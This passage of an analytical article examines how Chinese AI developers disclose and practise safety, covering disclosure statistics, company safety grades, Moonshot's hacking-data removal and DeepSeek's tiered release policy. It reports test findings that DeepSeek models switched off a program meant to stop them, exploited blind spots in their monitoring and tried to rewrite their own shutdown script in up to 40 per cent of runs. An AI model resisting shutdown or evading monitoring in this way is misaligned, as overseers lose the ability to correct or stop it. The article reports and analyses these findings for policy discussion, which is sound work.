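| A safety result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety information | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases in the first row include the nine in the second, and subtraction gives the 13 in the third. If a report must accompany a release, as Thorbecke's wording implies, the right figure is closer to 1.1 per cent than to 3.6. A result that appears months later may still help researchers, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded the model.

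The analysis measures disclosure, so the companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. It also counts every release equally. A company that published test results for its most powerful model but not for 49 small versions would score 2 per cent, even if the small models were harmless. Many releases since 2021 were also far too weak to escape anyone's control. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so the figure can't show how much worse they are than American ones.

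Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more useful for that comparison, though it grades companies rather than individual models. Anthropic came first. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three failing grades went to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, so poor safety is not unique to China. Still, DeepSeek's grade is consistent with a Chinese industry that published little about safety before the autumn of 2026.

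### A change in the autumn of 2026

Several of the nine companies have since done more. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of the most serious risks. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

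Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking. The change was meant to prevent misuse and would do little to stop a model with a bad tendency from acting on its own. Still, Moonshot accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety, which its rivals could have exploited.

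Independent tests have found safety gaps in DeepSeek's models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an October evaluation by a Chinese safety group, which found stronger controls than in earlier versions. But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in its monitoring and, on long tasks, obey instructions meant to deceive it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the company's guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

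The difference between those two figures matters because the guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers. They prevent 70 per cent of the shutdown attempts for people who use the model through the company, but people who download the weights get no guardrails. A safeguard trained into the model is therefore much more useful to an open-weight developer than a filter around it.

DeepSeek acknowledged this problem in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* that the company will test without the server guardrails every model it plans to release openly. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones and puts it in one of three tiers.

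| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less capable than the best open-weight model | After it passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | Matches the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones | After further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Matches or beats the leading closed models | After committee approval, if a sufficient safety margin remains |

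A committee of at least seven people decides on the upper two tiers. Its members come from management and from teams including safety, law and product development, and it can invite outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the policy as internal, so the company will judge its own models. Liu doubts whether any developer will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

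The tiers also depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor published a model that could copy itself across the internet, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model in L1. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal would use the competitor's model instead, but less for loss of control, because each uncontrolled system adds to the danger. The safety tests in L1 might catch such a model, but its tier would not indicate the danger.

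Some of the ideas in the policy clearly came from published work, so nobody had to share them with DeepSeek privately. The policy refers to the red lines in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its description of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, is very close to the wording in the European Union's code of practice. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so, as safety researchers elsewhere do.

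### Access or incentive?

Chinese developers seem to have lacked more than access to safety techniques. Until recently they seem to have used little of what was already public, or at least to have published few results. Asia Society found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as an obligation to comply with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Those rules mostly covered content and information security, so a laboratory could comply fully without testing whether its model would resist a shutdown.

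The timing of the change also suggests that incentives played a part. No American government or company announced a large transfer of safety techniques in the autumn of 2026, yet Chinese companies began to do more on safety. They faced a more worried debate abroad, plans for a new law at home and embarrassing test results. In its article on DeepSeek's policy, Yicai mentions that OpenAI had paused some internal training and that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Such examples may make caution look normal for a leading company, but they may not have influenced DeepSeek's decision, which probably took more than a few weeks to prepare.

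The failing grades outside China are further evidence that lack of access is not the main obstacle. xAI can recruit from the same pool of engineers as Anthropic and read the same papers, and it has no trouble with export controls, yet it did not do much better than DeepSeek.

But incentives explain disclosure better than they explain control. A company can publish a system card within weeks of deciding to. Getting a model to stop rewriting its shutdown script is harder, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that it had not managed this by November. Published training methods might help, though they do not always transfer to other laboratories' models. The company might also need help from people who have solved the problem before, but American export rules make such private help difficult.

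Whether better access or stronger incentives would increase a company's use of safety techniques more can also depend on how many published techniques it already uses. Suppose 100 useful techniques exist, laboratories have published 60, and a Chinese company uses 10 of those. If laboratories publish the other 40 and the company adopts them at the same rate, it will use about 7 more. If it instead decides to use half of the 60 already published, it will use 20 more. But a company that already uses 50 of the 60 could add at most 10 from those, and would add about 33 from the other 40 if it adopted them at its current rate.

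American secrecy therefore made little difference while Chinese companies ignored most published safety work, but it will matter more if they start taking that work seriously. Regulation could quickly push them to do so. In July, the Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark to deal with problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). If they added a test for resistance to shutdown, companies used to treating safety as compliance would have to work on it. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie already expects that making self-improving AI safe will take international cooperation. His company is on the Entity List, so an American laboratory that wanted to help it would first have to ask the Commerce Department for permission or make the method public.
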